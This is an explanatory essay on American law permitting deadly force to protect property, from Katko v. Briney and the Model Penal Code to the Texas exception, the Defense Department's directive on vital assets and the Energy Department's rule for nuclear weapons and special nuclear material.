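# Deadly Force to Prevent the Theft of Property Vital to National Security

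## The ordinary rule against killing to protect property

American law generally forbids killing a person, or risking killing one, merely to keep a possession. An owner may push a thief away, chase him and take the goods back, but in most states he may not shoot the thief for the goods alone. A few federal rules, written chiefly for the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy, make an exception, allowing deadly force to prevent the theft of nuclear weapons, the material that goes into them and some other assets vital to national security. American law students usually learn the general rule from an Iowa case about old bottles and fruit jars.

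### Katko v. Briney

*Katko v. Briney*, which the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971, concerned a farmhouse that Bertha Briney had inherited in 1957 and where nobody had lived since. Over ten years intruders broke its windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the bedroom doorknob to the trigger, so that opening the door would fire it. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They put up no warning about the gun. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant who had already taken some bottles and jars from the house, came back with a friend for more. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot blew away much of his right leg above the ankle.

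Katko pleaded guilty to larceny of goods worth less than $20 and received a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Brineys appealed, arguing that the law let an owner set a spring gun in a dwelling or warehouse against a burglar or thief. The court upheld the verdict, with one justice dissenting.

Chief Justice Moore relied on William Prosser's treatise on torts (civil wrongs). Prosser wrote that the law places "a higher value upon human safety than upon mere rights in property", and concluded that nobody may defend land or goods with force calculated to kill or seriously injure unless the intruder also threatens the defender's own safety. Moore also cited a passage from the Restatement of Torts, an authoritative summary of American case law, under which an owner cannot do with a machine what he could not do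 in person. Edward Briney would therefore have had no more right to shoot Katko if he had been in the bedroom himself and Katko had threatened no one.

Moore also quoted the rule of an old Iowa case, *State v. Vance*. Under that rule, a person who kills to stop a mere trespass on property other than a dwelling commits murder, "though the killing be actually necessary to prevent the trespass". The owner therefore may not shoot even when that is the only way left to save the property.

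Katko sued for damages, but the same rule applies in criminal law. Moore cited convictions to show this, including that of a man whose spring gun killed an intruder in a boarded-up cabin. Justice Larson, dissenting, would have sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the Brineys meant to hit anyone. He also objected that the majority had not considered a trap in a building "housing valuable property". Under the majority's reasoning, the property's value should make no difference, because the majority weighed a life against property of any kind. Neither the majority nor Larson had reason to consider property that could itself kill people.

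### Deadly force, necessity, proportionality and imminence

Deadly force is force likely to cause death or serious bodily harm, or force whose user should know that it carries a substantial risk of doing so. Briney's shot at the legs was deadly force, whatever he hoped it would do, and would have been even if it had missed. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #66* explains that a person may use deadly force without meaning to injure anyone seriously and without doing so.

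Force is necessary when no lesser means would reasonably achieve the same protection. If a guard can stop a thief by closing a gate, shooting the thief is not necessary.

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive compared with the harm prevented. Killing a man to save a fruit jar fails this test even if nothing else would have saved the jar.

An imminent threat is a harm ready to happen. A man raising a pistol poses one, and a man who means to buy a pistol next month does not. (The Pentagon's definition ties imminence to circumstances more than to any fixed period of time, which will matter a good deal.)

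The Texas *Penal Code* combines necessity, imminence and proportionality in its general defense of necessity, which can excuse conduct that would otherwise be a crime. A person must reasonably believe that the conduct is immediately necessary to avoid imminent harm, and the urgency of avoiding that harm must clearly outweigh the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent. Each condition is independent of the others, and the ban on killing for property is fundamentally a rule about proportionality. In *Vance*, for example, the Iowa court accepted that the killing was necessary but still called it murder.

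### Exceptions that turn out to concern people

The criminal-law counterpart to *Katko* is section 3.06 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, adopted the code in 1962 for states to copy or adapt. By 1984, according to the institute's director, thirty-four states had enacted codes influenced by it.

Section 3.06 allows an owner to use force when he believes it immediately necessary to stop a trespass or to stop someone carrying off "tangible, movable property", though he must usually ask the person to desist first. He may also use force to retake the goods in fresh pursuit. The section allows deadly force in only two situations. The first is when someone is trying to put a person out of his dwelling with no claim of right to it. The second is to stop arson, burglary, robbery or other felonious theft or destruction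 of property, but only if the criminal has used or threatened deadly force, or if using any lesser force would expose the defender or someone else present to substantial danger of serious bodily injury. The section also excludes protective devices known to create a substantial risk of death, such as spring guns.

Most of the familiar cases in which people think the law lets them shoot to protect property involve danger to a person. Robbery is theft by force or threat against someone, so a victim who shoots a robber is defending himself. The Texas Legislature accordingly lists robbery with murder and kidnapping in its section on defense of persons. Burglary of an occupied home is similar, since the people inside cannot know what the intruder wants and may be unable to escape. Texas law presumes that a resident reasonably believed force was immediately necessary when someone was forcing his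 way into an occupied home, provided the resident did not provoke him and was not engaged in crime. The Briney farmhouse, by contrast, was empty, and the trial judge told the jury that breaking and entering it was not a felony of violence.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306*, which explains that state's adaptation of the model section, treats the danger cases as redundant. On this account, self-defense already covers them, and the section spells them out only because the general prohibition might otherwise mislead. That is nearly right, but the model code's self-defense section requires a person to retreat if he can do so in complete safety, unless he is at home or at work, and section 3.06 contains no such duty. On the text alone, then, an owner who meets three burglars outside his barn may shoot if grappling with them would be dangerous, even if he could have walked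 away unhurt. The dwelling clause is looser still, because it requires no separate proof of danger. The model code therefore gives property a little protection at the expense of life, though it never lets anyone kill an unthreatening thief for what he is carrying.

Other states write the rule more bluntly. The Maine Legislature's *Use of force in property offenses* allows an owner to use only nondeadly force against a thief, unless another section of the code permits more. Counsel Stack's *Colorado Statutes* likewise allows deadly force against a thief only in defense of oneself or another.

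Tennessee nearly abandoned the rule in 2026. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1847* (2026) would have let a person use deadly force against theft, property damage or attempted trespass if he reasonably believed either that nothing else would protect the property or that lesser force would put someone at risk. An owner in no danger could therefore have relied on the first condition alone. Stephen Crump, who heads the state's conference of district attorneys, told senators that an attempted trespass might be somebody turning around in a driveway, as NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee lawmakers debate proposed bills expanding the use of deadly force to* (2026) reported. The House amendment that became law dropped theft and trespass. It covers only a person in a place where he lawfully resides, and it requires both that nothing else would protect the property and that somebody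 already faces death, serious injury or grave sexual abuse, or would face it if the resident used lesser force.

Governor Bill Lee signed the bill on May 22, according to AmmoLand's *Tennessee SB1847 Deadly Force Bill Signed Into Law* (2026), and it took effect on July 1. In its list of new acts, the State of Tennessee summarizes the law as lowering the standard for deadly force to protect property. In *Why Tennessee’s New Deadly Force Law Matters Beyond Tennessee*, Stephens (2026) warned police officers about this kind of summary, which he thought would spread faster than the statute.

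### The Texas exception

Texas has a true exception, which can apply even when nobody is in danger. Under section 9.42 of its penal code, as it stood in August 2026, a person may use deadly force to protect land or tangible, movable property when he reasonably believes it is immediately necessary to prevent arson, burglary, robbery, or nighttime theft or criminal mischief. He may also use it to stop someone fleeing immediately after a burglary, robbery or nighttime theft from escaping with the property. In both cases, he must also reasonably believe that lesser force would expose someone to a substantial risk of death or serious injury, or that the property "cannot be protected or recovered by any other means".

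Suppose a man wakes at two in the morning and sees a stranger pushing his motorcycle down the road. The stranger is unarmed and runs when he hears a shout. Section 9.42 gives the owner a defense for shooting him if the owner reasonably believes he can't get the motorcycle back any other way. The shooting must still be necessary and immediate, but it need not be proportionate to the loss. The section sets no minimum value for the property, so the same defense would cover the theft of a bicycle.

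The result is odd because the owner of the motorcycle may shoot a fleeing man whom a Texas police officer, acting only to arrest him, may not. An officer making an arrest may use deadly force only if the offense involved the use or attempted use of deadly force, or if delay would create a substantial risk that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone. Section 9.43 extends the owner's privilege to anyone who has a legal duty to protect the property or whom the owner has asked to protect it, including hired guards. The privilege does not cover spring guns, because section 9.44 excludes deadly devices. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3553*, a 2025 bill, would have removed the words "during the nighttime", but they were still in the code a year later.

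### Three different acts

Arguments about shooting thieves often fail to distinguish three cases that the law treats differently. Suppose a guard finds a man at a storeroom door. If the man turns on him with a weapon and the guard fires, he is stopping a threat to life. If the man ignores him and keeps loading a bag, the guard who fires is stopping a theft in progress. If the man is already running for the fence with the bag, the guard who fires is shooting a fleeing thief.

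| Act | American Law Institute | Texas Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a person who threatens life | Yes, if the defender believes it necessary against death, serious injury, kidnapping or forced sex; he must first retreat if he safely can, except at home or work | Yes, if he reasonably believes it immediately necessary against deadly force or a listed violent crime; no duty to retreat if he is there by right, did not provoke the other and is not engaged in crime |
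| Stopping a theft in progress | Only if the thief has used or threatened deadly force, or lesser force would put someone present in serious danger | At night, also if nothing else would protect the property |
| Shooting a thief already fleeing | An arresting officer, for a felony, only if the crime involved deadly force or delay would risk death or serious injury | An owner, right after a burglary, robbery or night theft, if nothing else would recover the property |

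Guards have somewhat more freedom than householders to use deadly force when someone threatens life. Under the model code, a public officer who meets resistance while doing his duty need not back off to avoid a fight. A guard who sets out to stop an unarmed theft may thus be acting in ordinary self-defense a few seconds later, and many real shootings probably involve both protecting property and self-defense.

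With the fleeing thief the danger, if there is any, lies in the future. The model code does take account of future danger, but it asks about the man himself: whether *he* is likely to kill or seriously injure someone if he stays free. It also contains one rule of another kind, under which a guard may use any force he believes immediately necessary to stop a prisoner breaking out of jail, with no inquiry into how dangerous that prisoner is. (The Supreme Court has since set constitutional limits on shooting suspects in flight, in *Tennessee v. Garner*.)

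### Plutonium and model weights

Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235, the forms of these elements that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Federal rules grade it by quantity and usefulness for a weapon, from Category I, the most sensitive, to Category IV. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium, an amount one person could carry.

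Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, stored as files. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, even without the developer's consent. A thief can carry the weights out on a drive or copy them over a network. Copying leaves the original in place, so it fits poorly under statutes about "tangible, movable property".

Under the ordinary rule, a guard may not shoot an unarmed thief to stop him from taking property, even if nothing else would stop him. Texas makes an exception at night, whatever the property. The Pentagon's and the Energy Department's rules instead depend on what is being stolen. For a short list of objects, they let a guard, at any hour, shoot a thief who has threatened nobody.

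## The Pentagon's categories of property that may be defended with deadly force

The Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), or DoD Directive 5210.56, sets out the armed forces' exceptions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved it in November 2016. Change 1, of November 2020, updated job titles and references but not the rules on force. The directive applies to service members, civilian employees and armed contractors who guard property, police bases or investigate crimes. It does not apply to troops operating under rules of engagement, or to National Guard members serving under a state governor.

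Under paragraph 3.4, a guard may use deadly force against someone he reasonably believes to pose an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm, which is ordinary self-defense and defense of others. He may also use it to protect three kinds of property, without having to find that the thief or saboteur himself means to hurt anyone.

### Assets vital to national security

An asset vital to national security is property that the President has designated after determining two things about it: that its theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission, and that it would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. A prototype radar might meet the first condition and fail the second, because losing it could wreck a program without putting anyone in danger soon. The directive's examples are nuclear weapons, the facilities that command and control them, special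 nuclear material, and designated restricted areas containing "strategic operational assets, sensitive codes, or special access programs". (Special access programs are classified projects with tighter limits on who may know about them than ordinary secrecy rules impose.)

The definition covers "non-DoD or DoD property", so the President could designate property owned by another agency or a private company. The directive would still authorize only Defense Department personnel and their contractors to protect it. Energy Department guards work under a separate rule.

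A guard may fire only to prevent "actual theft or sabotage". Nobody can prevent a theft that is already complete, so "actual" must refer to a theft under way, not one the guard only suspects or expects. A man photographing a bunker from the road may be planning to rob it, but he isn't stealing anything yet. The directive does not define theft or the point at which it ends, so it is arguable whether a thief who has reached the parking lot with the goods is still stealing them or only fleeing.

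The President judges the danger before a guard ever sees a thief, and that judgment is about the property. The thief may be unarmed and may not even know what he is carrying. The Pentagon ties imminence more to circumstances than to a fixed period, which matters in a case like the theft of plutonium. A thief with enough plutonium for a bomb would need a long time to make one, so any deaths would be far off. One can argue that the threat is still imminent because the decisive step comes when the plutonium leaves the site, after which nobody may get another chance to stop him, but this stretches the meaning of "imminent" a long way.

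### Inherently dangerous property

Property is inherently dangerous if it would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in the hands of an unauthorized person. The on-scene commander, not the President, decides whether property qualifies, and it need not matter to any defense mission. The examples include portable missiles and rockets, guns, ammunition, explosives, chemical agents, and the germs and toxins that the government regulates as "select agents". Special nuclear material appears both here and among the vital assets, so a commander could authorize deadly force to protect a container of plutonium even if no President had designated it.

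The directive sets no minimum rank for the commander who makes this decision, so a lieutenant in charge of a convoy can apparently decide whether his troops may kill to prevent the theft of its cargo. The directive does set minimum ranks for approving who may carry a firearm. A major, or someone of equal or higher grade, must approve before a staff officer with no security job may openly carry a government pistol on duty, and a colonel must approve before he may conceal it. The decision about property presumably has no such requirement because there is no time to consult a senior officer during a theft.

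The examples also include property of fairly low value and danger. "Arms" and "ammunition" would cover one rifle or one box of cartridges, and the definition refers to unauthorized people in general, so it applies even to a teenager who wants a souvenir. Only the general requirement that force be reasonable could make it unlawful to shoot that teenager.

### National critical infrastructure

The third category consists of public utilities, or similar infrastructure vital to public health or safety, that the President has designated. He must have determined that damage to them would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The definition gives no more specific examples and does not require harm to a defense mission.

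Guards may use deadly force to prevent the "sabotage or destruction" of infrastructure that the President has designated. The clause omits theft, which makes sense for dams and water mains because they can't be carried off, but thieves do strip copper wire from electrical substations. At a designated substation, a guard could shoot a man who was trying to black out the city, but the clause doesn't authorize shooting a man merely for taking wire. It is less clear whether the guard could shoot a wire thief whose cutting was about to cause the same blackout. That would depend on whether "destruction" includes damage the thief doesn't intend.

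### Conditions that apply to all three

Before using deadly force to protect property in these categories, a guard must give an oral warning if the situation permits and the warning would not unreasonably increase the danger. He may not fire warning shots in the United States, except that the Navy may fire them over water at an approaching vessel under strict conditions. If lesser force could reasonably be expected to achieve the same result without unreasonably adding to the danger, he "should" use it. Surprisingly, the drafters wrote "must" for the warning but only "should" for lesser force, even though the lesser-force rule is the necessity condition.

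Above all, the force must be reasonable. The directive defines "reasonable" as in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that police force must be objectively reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

The list of circumstances is also open, since the department allows deadly force when reasonable, "including, but not limited to," the cases it names. The better reading is that guards may not add to the list themselves. Otherwise, the requirement that the President designate vital assets and infrastructure would be pointless, and the preceding subparagraph, under which deadly force is justified "only" against an imminent threat or in the listed circumstances, would limit nothing. But a lawyer defending a guard would certainly use the open wording to argue that the guard could shoot to protect something unlisted if doing so was reasonable. The heads of the military departments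 and defense agencies may make the rules on deadly force stricter, provided this does not unduly compromise national security or endanger their personnel.

### What changed after 1992

The Department of Defense's *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (1992), an earlier edition of the same directive, replaced one from 1969. It allowed deadly force only under conditions of "extreme necessity", as a last resort when all lesser means had failed or could not reasonably be used. It was looser about what counted as vital, requiring only that the "loss, damage, or compromise" of the asset would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission. Nobody had to be in danger, and the text did not name the official who would designate assets as vital. The prototype radar could therefore have qualified.

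The Department of Defense's *Carrying of Firearms and the Use of Force by DoD Personnel* (2011) came between the 1992 text and the current one, and its substance also falls between theirs.

| Point | February 1992 | April 2011 | November 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General condition | Extreme necessity and last resort | Necessity, with lesser means unavailable or exhausted and no added risk to innocent people | Reasonableness; lesser force "should" come first if it would do the job without unreasonable added danger |
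| Who designates vital assets | Not stated | The President | The President |
| Test for vital assets | Serious jeopardy to a defense mission | The same, plus an imminent threat to life or limb | Same as 2011 |
| Test for dangerous property | "Substantial potential danger" in unauthorized hands | Imminent threat in unauthorized hands | Same as 2011 |
| Critical infrastructure | No such category | Sabotage or destruction | Same as 2011 |
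| List of circumstances | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Catching a thief afterwards | Enough that he stole vital or dangerous assets | Serious offense, plus an imminent threat to people in the vicinity | Offense involving serious injury or the threat of it, plus an imminent threat to people in the vicinity if he escapes |

The last row probably matters most in practice. Suppose an unarmed depot worker walks out with a canister of nerve agent, hides it, and comes back to work the next day. Under the 1992 edition, the theft alone would have allowed guards to shoot him as he ran, if they had probable cause to believe he was the thief and nothing else would have stopped him. The 2011 edition also required an imminent threat, though it still referred to the property categories in describing that threat. The 2016 edition removed the reference. The worker has neither hurt nor threatened anyone, so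 under the current arrest clause the guards may not shoot him for running. The clause also covers only danger to people "in the vicinity", so it fits poorly when a thief plans to use the agent in a distant city.

Several of these changes are hard to date to a single year. The department reissued the directive in November 2001 under its 1992 title and made an administrative change to it in January 2002. In June 2005 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction containing "standing rules for the use of force", which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part. By its own terms, that instruction superseded the directive's guidance on force. A guide for military lawyers, *Domestic Law Handbook 2011* (2011), explains that the standing rules applied to forces, civilians and contractors on security duty at all department installations worldwide. A memo on use-of-force policy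 followed in July 2006, and the directive's 2011 edition canceled both the memo and the 2001 edition.

Presidential designation and the threat to life thus entered the rules by April 2011. They probably came in with the 2005 instruction, because the 2011 definition of critical infrastructure begins "For the purpose of DoD operations", a phrase that fits an instruction about operations better than a directive about arming guards. The 2011 edition allowed force to protect each kind of property when it "reasonably appears to be necessary". The 2016 drafters deleted those words from all three clauses, made the list non-exhaustive, and dropped the general condition about innocent people.

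Since 1992, the rule has narrowed what counts as vital property and tightened the limits on shooting a thief who has gotten away, but it now leaves more to the guard's judgment during the theft.

### The Army's rule on information and espionage

The Army once had a much broader rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 632.4). The rule dated from April 1983 and allowed deadly force in "extreme need" to prevent threatened theft, damage or espionage aimed at "property or information" that a commander or other competent authority had specified as vital to national security. The Department of the Army's *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (2017) reproduces the text as it still stood in July 2017.

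Every part of that sentence is broader than the Pentagon's current definition. It covered information in its own right, and it covered espionage, so a spy who copied a document and left the original behind could have been a lawful target. A threatened theft was enough, and a commander made the decision. The rule also had a lower tier for property or information that was only "substantially important" to national security, where the theft, damage or espionage had to be actual. This contrast supports reading "actual" in the Pentagon's directive as excluding threatened thefts. A soldier could also shoot to stop the escape of someone whose unauthorized presence near vital property or information reasonably suggested theft, sabotage or espionage, even if that person had taken nothing.

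The section is no longer in force. The Department of the Army's *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement* (2015) proposed to revise it, but the Army instead removed it through *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (2018), effective May 29, 2018. The Army explained that the part conveyed internal policy and was unnecessary, and referred readers to Army Regulation 190-14 for continuing guidance.

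The Army's working rules on espionage had changed long before 2018. The Department of the Army issued Regulation 190-14 in March 1993 to carry out the 1992 directive. An Army *Use of Force Briefing* (2002) based on that regulation repeats the directive's wording, including "extreme necessity" and the limit to actual theft or sabotage. The published code and the Army's own regulation therefore differed for about twenty-five years. Section 632.4 is no longer in force, so it does not show that soldiers may shoot spies today.

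### How the services carry the directive out

Each service issues its own orders to implement the directive, and these have tended to lag behind it. The Marine Corps' *Arming of Law Enforcement and Security Personnel and the Use of Force* (Marine Corps Order 5500.6H), issued in August 2011, still cited the January 2002 version of the directive, which the Pentagon had canceled that April. The order as amended in August 2013 cited the updated directive. Both versions of the order list the Joint Chiefs' instruction as the first reference and the directive as the second. The Air Force's counterpart is Instruction 31-117.

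The two sources of rules that rank above the services' own should agree. The chairman's 2005 instruction displaced the directive then in force, but the 2016 directive requires the chairman to recommend standing rules "consistent with this issuance", so the directive takes precedence again.

Some commands have used their freedom to set stricter rules. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *Use of Force by Security Directorate Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement* (2001) forbade the office's security staff to fire a gun to prevent the theft or destruction of property, and allowed deadly force only in defense of oneself or others. This is the ordinary civilian rule, even though the office's business is secret information and it would have been a likely command to let guards shoot people stealing classified papers.

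### The 2026 memo on personal firearms

The directive appears not to have been reissued since. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed the November 2020 text as the newest in June 2026. The Pentagon did change a related policy on April 2, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on off-duty service members who want to carry their own guns on base. Olay's *Hegseth authorizes off-duty service members to carry private firearms on installations*, published by Pentagon News, reported that officials must now presume such requests should be approved and must explain any refusal in detail and in writing. Commanders could already grant these requests under section 4 of the directive, but Hegseth complained that approval had been "virtually impossible" to get in practice, according to Army Times' *Pentagon expands firearm access for off-duty military members on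 base* (2026).

The memo, as Olay described it, deals with carrying guns for personal protection and does not change the property categories. The directive also treats the two subjects separately. Paragraph 3.4 authorizes force in the performance of "official duties", while section 4 requires people who carry private guns to follow federal, state and local law on deadly force. An off-duty sergeant who sees someone loading a crate of rifles into a van may therefore defend himself and others as any citizen may, but the directive does not authorize him to shoot to protect the rifles, as it does a gate guard whose official duty is to protect them.

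### Three thefts

In a hypothetical case, a man cuts through the fence of an ammunition depot and heads back towards the hole with a shoulder-fired missile. Portable missiles are on the list of inherently dangerous property, so the President need not have designated this one, and the theft is under way. The guard should shout a warning if he safely can. If a second guard at the hole can tackle the man without much added danger, he should. If there is nobody else and the man keeps going, the directive lets the guard fire, although the man has threatened no one and may not know how to work the launcher.

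The case is harder if the thief drives off with the missile in a pickup. Under the directive's rule on vehicles, guards may not shoot merely to disable a moving vehicle that threatens nobody. They may fire at a driver who poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but only if the benefit to public safety appears to outweigh the risk of a crash or a stray bullet. By definition, a missile in unauthorized hands creates an imminent threat, which helps justify shooting. But the vehicle rule concerns the danger the driver poses, and the drafters did not explain how the two rules fit together. A guard who can stop the truck by lowering a barrier would therefore be wise to do that instead of shooting.

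Suppose the thief takes an empty cargo truck from the motor pool. The truck may be worth far more than the missile, but it belongs to none of the categories. The guard may close the gate, block the road, pull the man out of the cab or use pepper spray, because the directive allows reasonable force short of deadly force to carry out assigned duties. If the driver steers at the guard, the guard may defend himself. He may not shoot the driver just to save the truck, even in Texas, where the law might allow a private owner to do so at night. If the truck is loaded with artillery shells, the theft falls under the rule, provided the guard knows the shells are there.

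The definition of vital assets mentions "sensitive codes", but only as one of the things a designated restricted area might contain, so the example of a vital asset is the area, not the codes. If a thief grabs a laptop holding such codes inside a restricted area, and the President's designation covers it, a guard may use deadly force to stop him. If an officer instead takes the laptop home without permission and a pickpocket steals it on a train, the codes are just as sensitive, but nothing on the train is a restricted area. An armed escort who gave chase could shoot only if the President had designated the laptop or the codes themselves. The argument that the laptop is inherently dangerous would be weak, because the listed examples are all weapons or substances that can kill more or less directly, whereas a stolen code usually has to be entered into a system first.

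Earlier rules would have treated the laptop differently. Under the 1992 edition, the codes would have qualified for protection with deadly force if someone had designated them as vital because their compromise would seriously jeopardize a defense mission, even without an imminent threat to life. Under the Army's 1983 rule, a commander could have specified the codes as vital information, and a soldier could then have shot an intruder who was photographing the screen if nothing less would have stopped him. Under the current directive, the photographer has sabotaged nothing, and a guard could call the act theft only by arguing that copying the codes counts as stealing them.

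## The Energy Department's rule for nuclear weapons and nuclear material

Most of the people who guard American nuclear weapons plants and the plutonium and enriched uranium inside them work for the Department of Energy or its contractors, so the Pentagon's directive does not bind them. They follow a much shorter rule, which the department published in July 1985 as part 1047 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). It covers protective force officers, the guards the department arms under section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act. Its section on deadly force, 1047.7, fills less than a page of the 2005 CFR, and FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, has the same wording.

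### The grounds for deadly force

Section 1047.7 allows deadly force only in "extreme necessity", when lesser means have failed or a guard cannot reasonably use them. The Pentagon's directive contained the same condition in 1992 but has since relaxed it to a reasonableness standard, so Energy Department guards now face a stricter general test than soldiers do. The section also permits deadly force "only when one or more" of five circumstances exists.

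Two of the rule's five grounds for deadly force concern danger to people. A guard may use it in self-defense against imminent death or serious injury, or to prevent a serious offense that puts someone else in the same danger, such as blowing up an occupied building. Two more grounds cover the protection of nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, and the last covers fleeing suspects.

Under the weapons clause, a guard may use deadly force if it reasonably appears necessary to stop anyone from stealing, sabotaging, or taking "unauthorized control" of a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device. The clause does not require imminent danger to anyone or a designation by the President. "Unauthorized control" covers intruders who barricade themselves in a bunker with a warhead, who could do great harm even if they never moved or sabotaged it. The Pentagon's rule on vital assets is limited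 to "actual" theft or sabotage, meaning theft or sabotage under way. The weapons clause omits that word, so an Energy Department guard may fire at a man who is still cutting through the vault door, provided nothing less would keep him out.

A guard must give a warning, such as an order to halt, if feasible. He may never fire warning shots.

### The Category II line

The clause on special nuclear material covers the same three acts but adds a minimum quantity. The guard must know or reasonably believe that "Category II or greater quantities" are present in the area or shipment from which the thief is taking the material. Part 1047 does not define Category II. For that, a reader has to turn to the department's internal orders, most recently the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023). The main quantities, in kilograms, are these:

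| Form | Plutonium, Category I | Plutonium, Category II | Plutonium, Category III | Uranium-235, Category I | Uranium-235, Category II | Uranium-235, Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure products, such as metal and bomb cores | 2 or more | 0.4 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 or more | 1 to 5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| High-grade material, such as oxides and fuel elements | 6 or more | 2 to 6 | 0.4 to 2 | 20 or more | 6 to 20 | 2 to 6 |
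| Low-grade material, such as weak solutions and residues | None | 16 or more | 3 to 16 | None | 50 or more | 8 to 50 |

Each range includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. Anything below Category III is Category IV, and every assembled weapon is Category I. The plutonium columns also apply to uranium-233.

A locked room that holds only a 500-gram piece of plutonium metal is a Category II area, and one that holds only a 300-gram piece is a Category III area. If an unarmed thief takes the larger piece and nothing else will stop him, the guard may shoot. If he takes the smaller piece, the guard may chase, tackle and arrest him, but may not shoot him to save the metal. The two pieces differ in volume by about two teaspoons. The category also depends on chemical form. For example, 500 grams of plutonium as oxide, which a thief would have to convert to metal or use less efficiently,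 falls in Category III.

For highly enriched uranium, the table counts only the uranium-235. A 1.1-kilogram lump of uranium metal enriched to 93 percent contains about 1.02 kilograms of uranium-235 and is Category II. A one-kilogram lump of the same metal contains 0.93 kilograms and is Category III.

The threshold applies to the amount of material in the area or shipment, regardless of how much the thief takes. Someone who takes 50 grams of plutonium from a vault containing ten kilograms has stolen from a Category I area, so the clause covers him. This makes sense from a guard's point of view, because he can't tell how much a fleeing thief is carrying. But it also allows deadly force over amounts far too small for a bomb. Even 400 grams, the minimum for Category II plutonium metal, is only about a fifteenth of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. The better argument for a low threshold is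 that a thief, or several working together, could accumulate enough for a bomb through small thefts.

The department's security planners call this accumulation "roll-up", and the clause does not clearly cover it. A thief who takes 250 grams of plutonium metal from each of two Category III rooms has not stolen from a Category II area. But he is now carrying 500 grams, a Category II quantity, so a guard who meets him in the corridor could argue that the corridor has become a Category II area.

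The rules for mixed material can also raise a room from Category III to Category II. If a room holds 0.3 kilograms of plutonium metal and 0.6 kilograms of plutonium as oxide, each lot alone is Category III. In such a mixture, the table's instructions count high-grade plutonium, here the oxide, at a third of its weight, so the effective total is 0.5 kilograms and the room is Category II. But the instructions don't add plutonium to uranium. A room with 0.3 kilograms of plutonium metal and 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 metal therefore stays in Category III, although it contains more bomb material than a room with 0.4 kilograms of plutonium alone.

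Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is Category IV in any amount, so a guard could not shoot under this clause to stop someone stealing a ton of it. The thief would have to enrich it much further to make a practical bomb. Highly irradiated material, such as fuel fresh from a reactor, is also Category IV in any amount, and it is dangerous to handle. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Categorization of Nuclear Material*, which it uses for exports, puts ten kilograms or more of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent in a higher category than smaller amounts.

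The 2023 order requires sites to control and account for separated neptunium-237 as special nuclear material, and gives it the same quantities as uranium-235. But part 1047 has its own definition of special nuclear material, which covers plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the department has formally determined to be special nuclear material under section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act. Without such a determination, a guard probably cannot rely on the clause to protect neptunium in any quantity.

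Because the department sets the quantities in internal orders, it can apparently change when its guards may kill a thief without amending the regulation. It canceled the 2023 order in August 2026, but contractors whose contracts include that order must follow it until their contracts are changed.

The Pentagon's directive sets no minimum quantity for special nuclear material, so a soldier guarding 100 grams of plutonium may have authority to shoot a thief when an Energy Department guard protecting the same amount would not.

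### Thieves who are getting away

The fifth ground lets a guard use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to apprehend someone or prevent his escape, in either of two situations. In the first, the guard reasonably believes the person has committed an offense of the kind the other four grounds describe, such as stealing a weapon or stealing material from a Category II area. In the second, the person is escaping with the help of a weapon or explosive, or otherwise indicates that he poses a significant threat to life unless apprehended without delay.

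In a footnote to this clause, the department explains that a completed theft is enough because it considers these offenses "to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm". A guard does not have to decide whether the particular thief running from him is dangerous, because the department has already made that judgment for everyone who commits such a theft. Whether a court must accept that judgment is a constitutional question. The rule covers thieves ranging from a gang with a warhead to a man with 50 grams of nuclear material in his pocket, and the department's judgment is much more convincing for the gang.

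The theft clauses do not depend on the footnote. If the thief is still in the vault, the guard relies on the clause about weapons or the clause about material, and neither requires a finding that anyone is in danger.

This clause is much broader than the Pentagon's current one, under which a completed theft is not enough by itself. Suppose a machinist at a plutonium plant takes metal from a Category I area, hides it at home and runs when guards confront him at work the next day. His theft meets the Energy Department's test for apprehension. The requirement of extreme necessity would probably still protect him from deadly force, since the guards know his name and address and the police could arrest him that evening. The requirement would protect him much less if he were driving towards the airport with the metal in the car.

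### Shipments

The clause on material covers shipments as well as fixed sites, and the clauses on weapons and escape do not limit where they apply. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, moves weapons and bomb material by road through its Office of Secure Transportation. The Department of Energy's *Protection Program Operations* (2016) lists the office among those that run armed protective forces. Armed federal agents travel with its convoys on public highways, while contractors employ most of the guards at the plants, and both the agents and the guards follow part 1047.

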